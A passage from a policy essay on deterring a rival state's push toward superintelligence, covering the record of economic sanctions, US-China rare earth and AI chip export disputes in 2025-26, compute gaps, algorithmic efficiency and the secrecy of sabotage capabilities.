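In *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*, Pape (1997) distinguishes several uses of economic pressure. Sanctions, in Pape's sense, reduce a country's overall prosperity to make its government change a political decision. A trade war uses similar measures to win better terms of trade. Economic warfare weakens an enemy's armed forces by shrinking the economy that supports them. A strategic embargo is a narrower version of economic warfare that withholds particular goods the enemy's military needs.

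Withholding advanced chips from a rival is a strategic embargo, and so a form of denial. Sanctions in the narrower sense are punishment. Many measures can do either:

| Measure | How it punishes | When it becomes denial |
|---|---|---|
| Tariffs | Exporters across the economy lose sales | Rarely |
| Trade embargo | The whole economy loses imports and export income | When it covers equipment that the project needs |
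| Exclusion from foreign banks | Firms struggle to borrow or to collect payments abroad | When the developer runs short of money |
| Visa bans | Officials, executives and their families cannot travel | When researchers cannot join the project |
| Penalties on particular firms and investors | Owners lose foreign customers and assets | When investors stop funding the project |

The Allied blockade of Germany in the First World War was meant both to weaken Germany militarily and to lead the German public to force a surrender. It contributed to Germany's military defeat, so Pape counts it as successful economic warfare. But it failed as a sanction because it did not lead the public to force a surrender.

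Sanctions can persuade a government directly that its policy isn't worth the cost, or they can turn the public against the government. Neither route puts much pressure on a private AI developer, which would bear little of the harm. Measures aimed at the developer itself, such as cutting it off from foreign customers, avoid this problem. But a government that wanted the project to continue could cover the developer's losses, probably for much less than a general embargo would cost the country.

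### How often sanctions have worked

The standard study of whether sanctions work is *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, by Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Ann Elliott. Its 1990 edition covered 115 cases since 1914. It scored each case from one to four on how far the sanctioning state got what it wanted, and from one to four on how much the sanctions contributed. A case counted as a success if the two scores multiplied to nine or more. By this measure, sanctions worked in 40 cases, or about a third. The success rate was 52 per cent for attempts to destabilise a government, 25 per cent for attempts to force a major change of policy and 20 per cent for attempts to weaken a country's military power. Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues (2007) extended the study to 174 cases.

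Pape went back through the 40 successes and accepted only five. He counted a case as a success only if the target conceded a significant part of the demand after sanctions were threatened or used, and if there was no more convincing explanation for its decision. Of the other 35 cases, he concluded that the target had not really conceded in eight, six were trade disputes, the evidence on three was unclear, and force had decided 18, through war, the threat of war or a foreign-backed coup. White-ruled Rhodesia, for example, came under sanctions in 1965 but suffered little economic harm for ten years. It sought a settlement only after guerrillas gained bases in Mozambique and more Soviet and Chinese aid.

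Pape's recount found five successes in 115 cases, or about 4 per cent. Elliott disputed the recount, and Pape defended it in *Why Economic Sanctions Still Do Not Work*. Pape's test fairly measures whether sanctions work on their own. However, a deterring state might well combine them with other pressure, and the test does not count as successes sanctions that made a military threat more effective.

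Few of the sanctions in the 40 cases were severe. Hufbauer and colleagues estimate that the target lost less than 1 per cent of its national output in 21 of them, and that only six targets lost more than 5 per cent. The cases therefore provide little evidence about the kind of economic punishment that a state might threaten if it feared a rival's superintelligence.

### Threats that never had to be carried out

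Like the lists of bombing campaigns and nuclear threats, a list of sanctions misses most of the threats that nobody had to carry out. As Drezner explains in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion* (2003), sanctions reduce trade for both sides, so a target that believes the threat and would rather concede than suffer the sanctions does best to concede at once. Governments therefore impose sanctions mostly on targets that have already decided to resist. Only five cases in Hufbauer and colleagues' 1990 data ended at the threat stage. They coded four of those as complete successes, although Pape attributes two of the four to military pressure.

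Drezner tested the argument on 195 American threats over trade barriers, labour standards and environmental protection, where official procedures leave a public record of each threat. The table shows how often the target made significant concessions:

| Subject | Dispute ended with a threat | The US imposed sanctions |
|---|---|---|
| Trade barriers | 40 of 71 (56 per cent) | 5 of 15 (33 per cent) |
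| Labour standards | 15 of 26 (58 per cent) | 0 of 7 |
| Environmental protection | 35 of 38 (92 per cent) | 20 of 38 (53 per cent) |
| All | 90 of 135 (67 per cent) | 25 of 60 (42 per cent) |

A larger database, TIES, includes threats of sanctions over every kind of issue. *Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions 1945-2005* (Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi, 2014) describes its 1,412 cases, 567 of which never went beyond a threat. The success rate ranges from 27 to 56 per cent. The lower figure counts only cases in which the target gave way as successes, and treats every unresolved case as a failure. The higher figure also counts negotiated settlements and leaves out cases without a known outcome. With settlements included, 262 of the 576 successes came before any sanctions began.

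Morgan and Kobayashi (2021), in *Talking to the Hand*, used the same database to study 625 threats. The target gave way to the threat in 134 cases, or 21 per cent. Governments went on to impose sanctions in 285 cases, and 93 of those sanctions worked, or 33 per cent. This looks like the reverse of Drezner's result, but the studies divide by different totals. Drezner's figure for threats leaves out every threat that failed and led to sanctions. Calculating the rates in the same way for both studies makes them look more alike:

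| What succeeded | Drezner | Morgan and Kobayashi |
|---|---|---|
| Threats, as a share of all threats | 46 per cent | 21 per cent |
| Threats, as a share of disputes that ended without sanctions | 67 per cent | 39 per cent |
| Sanctions, once imposed | 42 per cent | 33 per cent |
| Either, as a share of all threats | 59 per cent | 36 per cent |

Threats win concessions that a list of imposed sanctions would miss, but a government cannot assume that a threat is more likely to work than the sanctions themselves. Drezner's figures are probably higher partly because all 195 cases were American disputes over economic or regulatory policy.

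Morgan and Kobayashi also found that clear demands made threats more likely to succeed, and that threats over security matters, such as military action or territory, were less likely to. *Using the Carrot as the Stick* cites an analysis of the TIES data in which threats of severe costs were far more effective than threats of milder ones.

### A prize as large as AI leadership

A demand that a rival give up the lead in AI is a security demand, and usually a vague one. The rival also expects decades of conflict with the deterring state. *Conflict expectations and the paradox of economic coercion* (Drezner, 1998) found that targets concede less when they expect future conflict with the state imposing sanctions. They worry that conceding now will weaken them in the next dispute.

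Economic pressure has sometimes stopped a government from acquiring a dangerous technology. In 1975, the United States and Canada used the threat of economic penalties to make South Korea drop its plan to buy a French plant for reprocessing nuclear fuel. The following year, Taiwan promised the United States that it would give up reprocessing but, according to Pape, continued. China would be much harder to persuade because, unlike South Korea and Taiwan, it does not rely on American protection.

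In the running example, a punishment that is certain to be imposed has to exceed 35 when success is worth 100. If that success means a permanent 10 per cent increase in national output, sanctions would have to reduce output permanently by more than 3.5 per cent. If success were worth 1,000, which on the same scale would double the country's output, sanctions would have to reduce it by more than 57 per cent.

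*The Effects of Economic Sanctions* (Djankov and Su, 2024) reviews economists' widely differing estimates of how much sanctions cost. One study found that multilateral sanctions cut annual growth by over two percentage points, with a total loss of about a quarter of output over ten years. Another, covering more than a thousand sanctions, found an immediate fall of only 0.4 per cent in income per person and no lasting effect. A loss as large as the first study found would be more than enough to deter a state from pursuing the smaller prize, but nowhere near enough for the larger one. That study also measured multilateral sanctions, and the United States and China can each veto UN Security Council sanctions against themselves.

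Like other slow punishments, sanctions may take effect too late. Sanctions that cut a country's growth by two percentage points a year would leave it only about 2 per cent poorer after the first year than it would otherwise have been. In December 1990, Hufbauer and Schott told Congress that sanctions would probably force Iraq out of Kuwait but would take one to two years to do so. About half of the cases in the TIES sanctions dataset with a known end date lasted longer than a year.

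Threatening sanctions can even help the racing state prepare for them. Djankov and Su cite evidence that trade rises when a government threatens sanctions, because firms stockpile goods. A state that expected an embargo would presumably hurry to buy the foreign equipment its AI project needed.

Pape notes that modern states can usually find substitutes for the goods that sanctions cut off, that nationalism makes people willing to endure hardship, and that even unpopular rulers can often shift the burden onto their opponents. Djankov and Su report that sanctions are more likely to work against democracies, because their governments are more sensitive to the public's losses. This might make the United States easier to punish than China, although the US economy is also harder to damage.

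Economic punishment alone is unlikely to deter a government that expects a decisive advantage from its AI project. It is more likely to deter one that expects a modest gain or is already unsure about the project.

### The dispute over rare earths

The United States and China showed in 2025 how much they can hurt each other economically. In April, the United States raised its tariffs on most Chinese goods to 145 per cent. China responded with tariffs of 125 per cent and restricted exports of several rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets, motors and weapons. In May, the two governments agreed to cut the tariffs. In October, China widened the restrictions, and President Trump threatened a further tariff of 100 per cent. At the end of that month, Trump and Xi Jinping reached a truce. China suspended the new restrictions for a year. The United States halved one of its remaining tariffs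 and suspended a rule that would have extended its export blacklist to the subsidiaries of listed companies.

China's export restrictions were a threat to withhold inputs, but China used them mainly as punishment. It wanted the United States to change its trade policy and offered to resume exports in return. AlterNet's *Trump races to stop November 10 time bomb* (2026) warned that a return of the controls could halt production of everything from smartphones to F-35 fighter jets.

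China has kept this threat in reserve. On 9 November 2026, it extended the suspension of its new rare earth controls by only two months, to 10 January, according to Business Standard's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January 10* (2026). The suspension also covers industrial diamonds and lithium battery technology. Two weeks later, after another summit between Trump and Xi, China extended a separate suspension to 27 January, according to The News International's *China makes fresh move on critical minerals in US trade war* (2026). It covers minerals that chipmakers use, such as gallium and germanium. Short extensions let China renew the pressure every few weeks, but they also give American firms a reason to look for other suppliers.

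China's threat quickly won concessions, but they were mostly on trade, and Pape would call the dispute a trade war. The concession most closely related to AI made AI development easier, because it gave Chinese developers more compute. In April 2025, the United States had blocked sales to China of the H20, an AI chip made by the American company Nvidia. It reversed the decision in July, and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, linked the reversal to the agreement on rare-earth magnets.

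Neither the US nor China publicly made its trade concessions depend on the other slowing its AI research, so their dispute does not show whether such a demand would work. When Xi visited the White House in September 2026, the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on superintelligence and set up a channel for reporting incidents. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, points out that neither measure would restrain AI development and that the agreement has no enforcement mechanism. Open Magazine's *China extends critical mineral export restrictions suspension to US until January 2027* (2026) describes the wider contest over chips and AI as unresolved.

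### Penalties for breaking safety standards

Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, proposes sanctions with a narrower aim in the collection by Kreps and colleagues. States would first agree on basic standards: humans must oversee AI systems, developers must protect the most capable models from theft, and models must not help people make weapons of mass destruction. Auditors would check compliance. A state that broke the rules or left the scheme could face tariffs on AI or unrelated goods, restrictions on financial transactions, visa revocations or a full embargo. It could also lose access to chips and, in extreme cases, face military action. States that complied might get early access to new AI capabilities.

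A penalty for unsafe methods can be much smaller than one meant to stop a project. In the earlier example of a state choosing between recursion and slower research, a guaranteed penalty of just over 20 on recursion would make the slower method more attractive, but stopping a state with no other method would take a penalty of more than 35. If success is worth 1,000, the figures are 200 and 575. Brundage also wants each response to have a clear trigger, which fits Morgan and Kobayashi's finding about clear demands.

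The standards would still be hard to enforce. Brundage accepts that outsiders probably cannot tell from visible signs alone whether a data centre is doing authorised work, so auditors would need to check the hardware and software. Djankov and Su conclude that sanctions are effective only when their goal is easy to measure. Their evidence is correlational, so it is not conclusive, but "unsafe AI research" would plainly be harder to measure than an invasion.

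Brundage expects sanctions to work best if many countries impose them together. In the TIES data, multilateral sanctions succeeded 51 per cent of the time and unilateral ones 31 per cent. The gap may be partly because governments find it easier to form coalitions against weak or unpopular targets. For AI projects, the most likely targets are the world's two largest economies, and either could offer other countries good reasons not to join a coalition against it.

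A coalition of middle powers, such as Japan, South Korea and the larger European countries, could try to punish whichever of the two began a dash. But several of these countries depend on American military protection, and all of them would lose a lot of trade. Their best leverage may be over the supply of chips, since the Netherlands makes essential manufacturing equipment and South Korea makes advanced chips, but withholding these would be denial rather than punishment.

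Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, suggest an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies. Firms that ignored its standards could lose access to lucrative markets, so the punishment would fall directly on developers. But the cartel's main purpose would be to make military AI distinguishable from civilian AI, and its members could keep racing.

Countries outside a coalition can offset much of the effect of its sanctions. After sanctions hit Iran in 2008, exporters redirected two-thirds of their non-oil sales to other countries, and total exports rose. *The Global Sanctions Data Base* (Yalcin, Felbermayr and colleagues) finds that Russia's trade with India, China and Turkey has become cheaper, which may offset Western sanctions or even leave Russia better off. Coalition members can also lose their resolve. When Russia retaliated against the sanctions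 that followed its 2014 annexation of Crimea, many Western countries dropped their own sanctions or enforced them laxly.

A coalition could save time by agreeing on penalties in advance. The United States already has laws that call for sanctions on countries that sponsor terrorism or spread nuclear weapons, and a similar law could apply when auditors reported a breach. Freezing a company's foreign assets could take only days, but harm to the wider economy would still take months or years. Sanctions would have more time to work if a refusal to admit auditors triggered them, well before any recursion began. But a government could plausibly say at that stage that it was only protecting commercial secrets.

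## Withholding chips, and how better algorithms undo it

A government can also use denial by refusing to sell a rival the chips its AI project needs. The United States has restricted chip sales to China since October 2022, and China still has far less computing power than the United States. Chinese models have stayed closer in ability to American ones than that shortage would suggest, partly because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from fewer chips.

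### Why advanced chips are a choke point

A rival can copy an algorithm or a dataset, but it has to buy or build its chips. ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) explains that an AI chip contains billions of transistors and that only a few companies can make one. The chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which is scarce, to supply data fast enough to keep them working. Nvidia designs many of the best chips, and TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan. A government with power over a few of these firms can restrict the whole supply.

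Hendrycks and colleagues compare chips to uranium, which states secured to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. The comparison is flawed because physics sets a minimum amount of fissile material for a bomb, but nobody knows of a similar minimum amount of compute for a given AI ability. For years, developers have been reducing the amount needed.

Besides lowering the chance of success, p, chip controls raise the project's cost, K, because the rival pays more for the chips it can still get. The controls risk trade retaliation but are much less likely than an attack to start a war. However, the rival keeps the chips it already owns, so the controls mostly slow the growth of its compute and work best if they start early.

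### The rules in late 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security, an agency of the US Commerce Department, issued the first controls on 7 October 2022. It revised them a year later in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). Two rules from 2026 matter most now:

| Who wants the compute | American rule in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Buyers in China, for chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200 | The agency reviews each application |
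| Buyers in China, for stronger chips | The agency normally refuses |
| Chinese-owned companies in other countries | The agency normally refuses |
| Foreign data centres that rent a lot of compute to Chinese companies | They need a licence |
| Buyers in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil | They need a licence, unless the company is American |

The first row comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect in January. The exporter must show that American customers will not wait longer for their orders, and an independent American laboratory must test the chips. Shipments of a chip to China may not exceed half the number sold for use in the United States.

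The last two rows come from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule in force since 19 November. Chinese companies could previously use advanced chips by renting them abroad. Data centres that already serve these companies have 90 days to get a licence. The rule exempts the recommendation systems that shops and social media companies use.

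The law firm Morrison Foerster's guide *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold for renting as 12 million units of "total processing performance", or about 760 H200s. This measure multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. Running at 40 per cent of their top speed, 760 H200s could perform nearly 10²⁵ operations in a year. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk, so a Chinese company could still train a large model slowly without the company renting out the chips needing a licence. The rule counts data centres together if they are linked and share work.

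The policy has not moved steadily in one direction. After meeting Xi Jinping in October 2025, Donald Trump said that the United States would allow H200 sales to approved Chinese customers and take 25 per cent of the proceeds. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Washington approved ten companies and that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter ending in October. Nvidia then stopped shipping them without explaining why. The controls are therefore less automatic than an army on a border, because officials must decide on each licence and a president can trade chips for something else at a summit.

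China is now withholding some chips itself. About 600,000 H200s are in Hong Kong because Beijing, which wants to depend less on American technology, has not approved large-scale imports. A government racing toward superintelligence would be unlikely to leave them there. Beijing may not be racing yet, or it may think that Chinese chipmakers need protected customers if it is to race later.

### How large the compute gap is

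Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs and production data that 72 per cent of the AI compute added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including chips made there, a ratio of about seven to one. *Why America Wins*, by the forecasting non-profit AI Futures Project, puts China's share at about 15 per cent and that of all other countries at 10 per cent, which leaves the United States with about 75 per cent, or five times China's share.

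Neither ratio shows exactly who is using the chips. A Chinese company can rent compute in Malaysia, and an American company can own a data centre in Europe. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* counts by owner instead and finds that, at the end of 2025, five American companies held 71 per cent of the compute it tracks, which includes only the main brands of chip.

Smuggling makes the Chinese total particularly uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, an older chip that calculates about as fast as the H200 but has less memory. The middle estimate, 660,000, is about a third of China's compute. If the rest of the calculation is right, China had between 1.6 million and 2.9 million H100-equivalents in total.

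Some of the evidence of smuggling comes from mismatched trade records. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee on 3 December that he believed computers containing the company's chips were being smuggled (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Hendrycks and colleagues recommend tracking chip inventories and building location reporting into the chips, mainly to keep them from terrorists and small hostile states. These measures would also make it harder to smuggle chips to China.

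Chinese factories cannot yet fill the gap. Epoch AI expects Huawei, the leading Chinese maker of AI chips, to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Without foreign memory, that figure could fall to around 1 per cent by 2028. Chinese memory production is growing, so Nvidia's advantage in usable memory should shrink from 73 times to 11 times over those two years. But Nvidia will get about nine times as much compute as Huawei from each gigabyte, up from nearly three times, so its total output would be about 100 times Huawei's. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much memory as China made for it, Epoch AI calculates that it would reach only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's output.

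Huawei can still build large data centres. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes one in Inner Mongolia that runs entirely on Huawei's own chips. It has about 81,000 H100-equivalents and could grow to 141,000 by early 2028. The world's largest AI data centre, in Tennessee, has about 14 times Horinger's current compute. Chinese chips also have worse software, which Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes as bug-prone and poorly documented. It predicts that Chinese developers will prefer Western chips for some years, though they can train on domestic chips at extra cost, as Meituan has done.

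A change in American policy could close much of the gap faster than Huawei can. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, estimates that exporting three million H200s in 2026 would give China more compute than it could produce itself until at least 2028. By Epoch AI's middle estimate, three million is also more than China's whole stock at the end of 2025.

The gap reflects lower Chinese spending as well as the controls. AI Futures Project tentatively estimates that the controls make compute about 60 per cent more expensive for Chinese companies, which were also spending about a quarter as much as American ones on AI chips in 2025. Together these figures imply a 6.4-fold gap, close to Epoch AI's figure of seven. If spending stayed the same, lifting the controls would still leave a fourfold gap. But Chinese companies might well spend more if they could buy all the chips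 they wanted, so the 60 per cent figure probably understates the controls' effect.

### Measuring algorithmic efficiency

The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) reports that the index put the gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7 per cent in 2026. In May 2023 it was between 17.5 and 31.6 percentage points. The newer index described earlier shows a wider gap, and scores can hide large differences in compute. Even so, Chinese developers have done much better than a sevenfold shortage would suggest if everyone needed the same compute for the same result.

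Algorithmic efficiency is how much ability a developer gets from a given amount of compute. If a new method needs 10,000 chips to match what an old one did with 30,000 in the same time, efficiency has tripled. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) defines the gain as a function f(C), where training with the new method on C/f(C) units of compute gives the same performance as the old method on C units. The gain may differ between small and large training runs.

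The best-known measurement comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) by Anson Ho and colleagues, mostly at Epoch AI. They compared hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023 to estimate how much of the improvement came from compute and how much from better methods. They estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, a gain of 2.83 times a year. Their 95 per cent interval was five to 14 months, which corresponds to yearly gains of about 5.3 to 1.8 times. Gundlach and colleagues cite Whitfill, who argues that the study may have overstated the total gain about tenfold because developers with better methods also tended to use more compute.

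Gundlach and colleagues, most of them at MIT, ran experiments to find the source of the gains. They took a small modern language model, removed recent improvements one at a time, and measured how much extra compute it needed to perform as well as before. Most of the improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two.

They then compared two designs at increasing sizes. The older one, the LSTM, reads text in sequence. The transformer, introduced in 2017, can process a whole passage at once and is the basis of modern language models. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. If the trend holds up to the scale of 2023 training runs, the transformer is 352 times as efficient at that scale. A better balance between the size of a model and the amount of text it learns from multiplies efficiency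 by a further 3.7, and all other improvements multiply it by 2.6.

The total gain is about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year, compared with Ho and colleagues' total of 22,000-fold. On a logarithmic scale, 88 per cent of the gain comes from the two changes that matter more in larger training runs.

The largest model in these experiments had only 29 million parameters, a tiny fraction of the size of a frontier model, so applying the results to frontier models requires a long extrapolation. The experiments also leave out better training data and everything developers have learned since 2023. Gundlach and colleagues cite one estimate that reasoning, in which a model works through a problem at length before answering, improves models as much as ten times the training compute would, though reasoning models take more compute to run. A yearly gain of two to three times summarizes the record up to 2023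 reasonably well, but it is weak evidence about the rate in 2026.

Measured past gains also depend on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a developer that trains models of one modern design with more compute each year. The design seems to become 63 per cent more efficient each year when compared with LSTMs, but it is always twice as efficient as an ordinary transformer. A Chinese developer already uses transformers, so it needs gains over its current methods, and those gains could be much smaller than the historical rate.

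### How long a shortage delays a project

Suppose that a project would need R times as much compute as it has to reach some fixed level of ability with today's methods. Each year, better algorithms divide the necessary compute by a, and new chips multiply the available compute by g. After t years the shortage has shrunk from R to R/(ag)ᵗ. The project reaches the threshold when this equals one, so the delay is

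t = ln R / ln(ag)

If compute is short by a factor of 100, and each year efficiency triples and compute doubles, the delay is ln 100 / ln 6, or 2.6 years. Without better algorithms, it would be 6.6 years. The table gives the delay for the two measured rates of efficiency gain. A compute growth rate of 4.1 is the historical rate for training notable models, and a rate of 1 means the project gets no extra compute.

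| Yearly efficiency gain | No growth in compute | Compute doubles each year | Compute grows 4.1 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Never | 6.6 years | 3.3 years |
| 2.1 times | 6.2 years | 3.2 years | 2.1 years |
| 2.83 times | 4.4 years | 2.7 years | 1.9 years |

Therefore, if algorithms keep improving at their past rate and R is 100, even a complete halt in chip supply delays the project by only a few years, though nobody knows the true R for superintelligence.

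If R is seven, the gap between the United States and China, and Chinese training compute grows by a factor of 4.1 a year, the formula implies that China should match an American model after nine to 11 months. Epoch AI estimates the actual lag at about seven months. That is fairly close, given that the largest training runs may differ by more or less than the national totals and that Chinese developers can copy as well as invent.

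The delay depends on the logarithm of R, so worsening a shortage adds only modestly to it. At the rates in the first example, each doubling of R adds 4.6 months, and a 60 per cent price increase on a fixed budget adds about three. Controls that slow the growth of compute lengthen the delay more. When efficiency improves 2.1 times a year and R is 100, cutting compute growth from 4.1 to 2 times a year adds more than a year.

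Whether withholding chips deters a state can depend on a small disagreement about how fast algorithms improve. Suppose a dash is worthwhile only if it succeeds within three years, R is 100 and compute doubles each year. The state then needs algorithmic efficiency to grow at least 2.32-fold a year. Gundlach and colleagues' figure is below that, while Ho and colleagues' is high enough. A government that thought the two equally likely to be right would put its chance of success in the running example at 30 per cent instead of 60. Racing would then be worth 25, still slightly more than the 20 it gets from holding back.

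### Why a lead can outlast the threshold

The leader gains from better algorithms too. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown distinguish two effects of an efficiency gain. The access effect is that more developers can reach a given level of ability. The performance effect is that each developer can reach a higher level with the compute it already has.

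Suppose a dangerous ability needs 700 units of compute today, and the leader has 700 and the follower 100. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year and neither gets more chips, after two years the follower has the equivalent of 900 units and has passed the threshold. The leader has the equivalent of 6,300, so its advantage is still sevenfold, and it had the dangerous ability almost two years before the follower did.

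Chip controls therefore help a government that fears falling behind more than one that fears an accident. A follower that loses control of its AI can cause a catastrophe even if a better system exists elsewhere. Pilz, Heim and Brown expect the developers with the most compute to find dangerous abilities first, which would give them some time to prepare defences before others catch up. But the leader might also be the first to lose control of its AI.

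A lead in time can shrink even when the ratio of compute stays constant. At a threefold yearly gain, the follower in this example reaches each level 1.8 years after the leader. If algorithms improved twice as quickly, the yearly gain would be ninefold (three times three), and the lag would fall to about 11 months. The gap in ability at any moment would be just as wide, but the leader would have less time to turn it into a military advantage before the follower reached the same level.

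### Copying a model and running it

The follower can avoid having to discover everything itself by using distillation, which means training its model on the answers of a stronger one. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek describes training a mid-sized model on examples produced by its best reasoning model. The smaller model solved 72.6 per cent of the problems on a hard mathematics test. A similar model that DeepSeek instead trained with large-scale reinforcement learning, a costly process of trial and error, solved only 47 per cent.

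Distillation lowers R for a follower as long as the follower can query the leading model. American companies try to detect and block this, but they cannot easily stop it altogether because they sell access to the public. A state making a dash could keep its best models secret. So although distillation may explain some of China's success in keeping up with commercial AI, that success does not show that China could keep up with a closed military project.

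Stealing the weights saves the follower even more compute. In November 2026 the United States removed a special export classification for model weights along with most of the unenforced AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration had issued in January 2025. The change probably has little effect on theft, since spies would have ignored the licence requirement.

With either method, the follower still needs chips to run the model. Hendrycks and colleagues expect a country's power to depend on how many AI agents its chips can run as well as on how capable those agents are. If the leader can run 10,000 AI researchers, a follower with the same model and a seventh of the compute can run about 1,400. Chip controls would still restrain a rival that had stolen everything else, especially as reasoning models use more compute per answer. Better algorithms can also reduce the compute needed to run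 models, but again for both sides.

Gundlach and colleagues give another reason controls could still work. An improvement that matters only in large training runs may look unimpressive or even harmful in a small test. A developer short of compute might discard it, so limits on chips may slow the discovery of better algorithms as well as their use. If a follower's own efficiency gain fell from 2.83 times a year to 1.3, and its compute doubled each year, a 100-fold shortage would last 4.8 years instead of 2.7. This protection disappears when the leader publishes the idea, since the follower then knows what is worth trying at scale. China's leading developers also have enough compute to detect many of these gains themselves.

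AI that speeds up algorithm research could help either the follower or the leader. If it doubled the speed of research worldwide, a 2.1-fold yearly gain would become 4.4-fold, and the 3.2-year delay in the table would drop to 2.1 years. But automated researchers need compute to run and to experiment. If only the leader had enough compute to double its research speed, its sevenfold advantage in effective compute would grow to nearly 15-fold within a year. The follower's best response would be to steal the new algorithms, which might fit on a few pages and which it could use without stealing any chips.

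### Lower thresholds and limits on research

A rule meant to withhold a fixed level of ability has to become stricter as algorithms improve. The American threshold for renting is now about 760 H200s. To withhold the same ability after three years, the government would have to lower the threshold to about 80 chips if efficiency grows 2.1 times a year, or to about 30 if it grows 2.83 times. After five years, the thresholds would be 19 and 4 chips.

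Each reduction would bring more universities, hospitals and ordinary businesses under the rule, giving officials many more sites to watch. A few chips are also much easier to smuggle than several hundred. The government would also have to guess how quickly to lower the threshold. If it followed the historical rate while methods were barely improving, it would restrict a lot of harmless computing for no benefit. MIRI adds that developers can considerably improve a model after training it, in ways they do not fully foresee, so a limit based on the original training run can miss some of the model's eventual capabilities.

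The other proposal is to slow algorithmic progress. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Aaron Scher and colleagues at MIRI, would limit training compute and restrict research that would make those limits ineffective. In the formula, this brings *a*, the yearly efficiency gain, closer to one, so a given shortage of chips lasts longer. If compute doubles each year and *R* is 100, reducing *a* from 2.83 to 1.5 would extend the delay from 2.7 to 4.2 years.

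Such restrictions would also slow work that reduces AI's cost and electricity use. They would be hard to define, because a technique that saves compute in a medical model may do the same in a dangerous one. Governments would also have to police what scientists study and publish. A state could not credibly ask its rival to accept these restrictions without accepting them too, and so giving up some of its own progress.

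Secrecy is an easier way to keep algorithms from a rival. Companies already practise it for commercial reasons, as Anthropic did with METR's evidence. But secrecy leaves the leader free to keep improving, so it can make a rival more afraid of a dash without reducing the danger that the leader loses control. Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to check what a developer is doing.

An agreed limit would be hard to verify, because a few researchers can work out an idea on paper and test it on a small number of chips. Inspectors would be more likely to notice the large experiments that developers need to find out which ideas work at scale. If Gundlach and colleagues are right about where most past gains came from, those experiments are the most important to watch.

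## Sabotage and attack as denial, and the need for secrecy

A government can announce its limits on chip sales without weakening them, but sabotage often works only while the target doesn't know how it would happen. If a deterring state reveals that it can spoil a training run by exploiting a weakness in a developer's computers, the developer will fix the weakness. If the state says nothing, its rival may not realise it has anything to fear.

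Green and Long (2017), in *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, illustrate the problem with Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove*. In the film, the Soviet Union has built a machine that will destroy all life on earth if anyone attacks, but has kept it secret, so it deters nobody. The Soviet leaders could have announced the machine and it would still have worked. But if a state reveals that it has secret access to its rival's computers, the rival can close off that access.

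### What states reveal and what they hide

Green and Long are interested in "clandestine" capabilities, which, unlike a new tank, may stop working once an enemy learns about them. In the 1960s, the United States kept secret how well it could track Soviet missile submarines because it feared that the Soviet Union would make them quieter. A spy ring eventually gave the secret away, and the United States needed years to recover some of what it had lost.

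Green and Long think that a government deciding whether to reveal a secret capability should consider whether it has other ways to achieve the same effect, and how easily the enemy could respond. According to East German intelligence, the United States developed Canopy Wing in the early 1980s to interfere with Soviet military command systems. The United States had a strong reason to hide the programme, because nothing else could do the same job and the Soviet Union could probably fix the weaknesses cheaply. In 1983, the United States released intercepted Soviet radio conversations to show that Moscow was lying about how it had shot down a Korean airliner. The United States had other sources of intelligence, and the Soviet air defence forces were likely to resist an expensive change to their communications.

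By this test, a deterring state should hide its ways into an AI developer's network, because the developer might close them within days. It can speak more freely about its ability to disrupt things that take years to replace, such as power stations and chip factories.

*Conceal or Reveal?* (Green and Long) applies the same two considerations to long peacetime rivalries. *Article Review 145* (Holmes, 2020) explains that earlier scholars had mostly studied crises and wars, when losing a military advantage does the most harm. In a long competition, a government may gain more by impressing rivals and allies. The AI race has been a peacetime competition so far, but a dash would look more like a crisis. Secrecy would then become more valuable just when the deterring state most needed its rival to believe the threat.

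A government can sometimes reveal what a weapon does while hiding how it does it. In the 1980s, the United States let the Soviet Union learn that American stealth aircraft worked but apparently fed it false information about the technology. In 1988 the CIA still had no evidence of a Soviet countermeasure. Hiding the method would be harder with AI sabotage, because a demonstration would leave the developer with a damaged system to examine.

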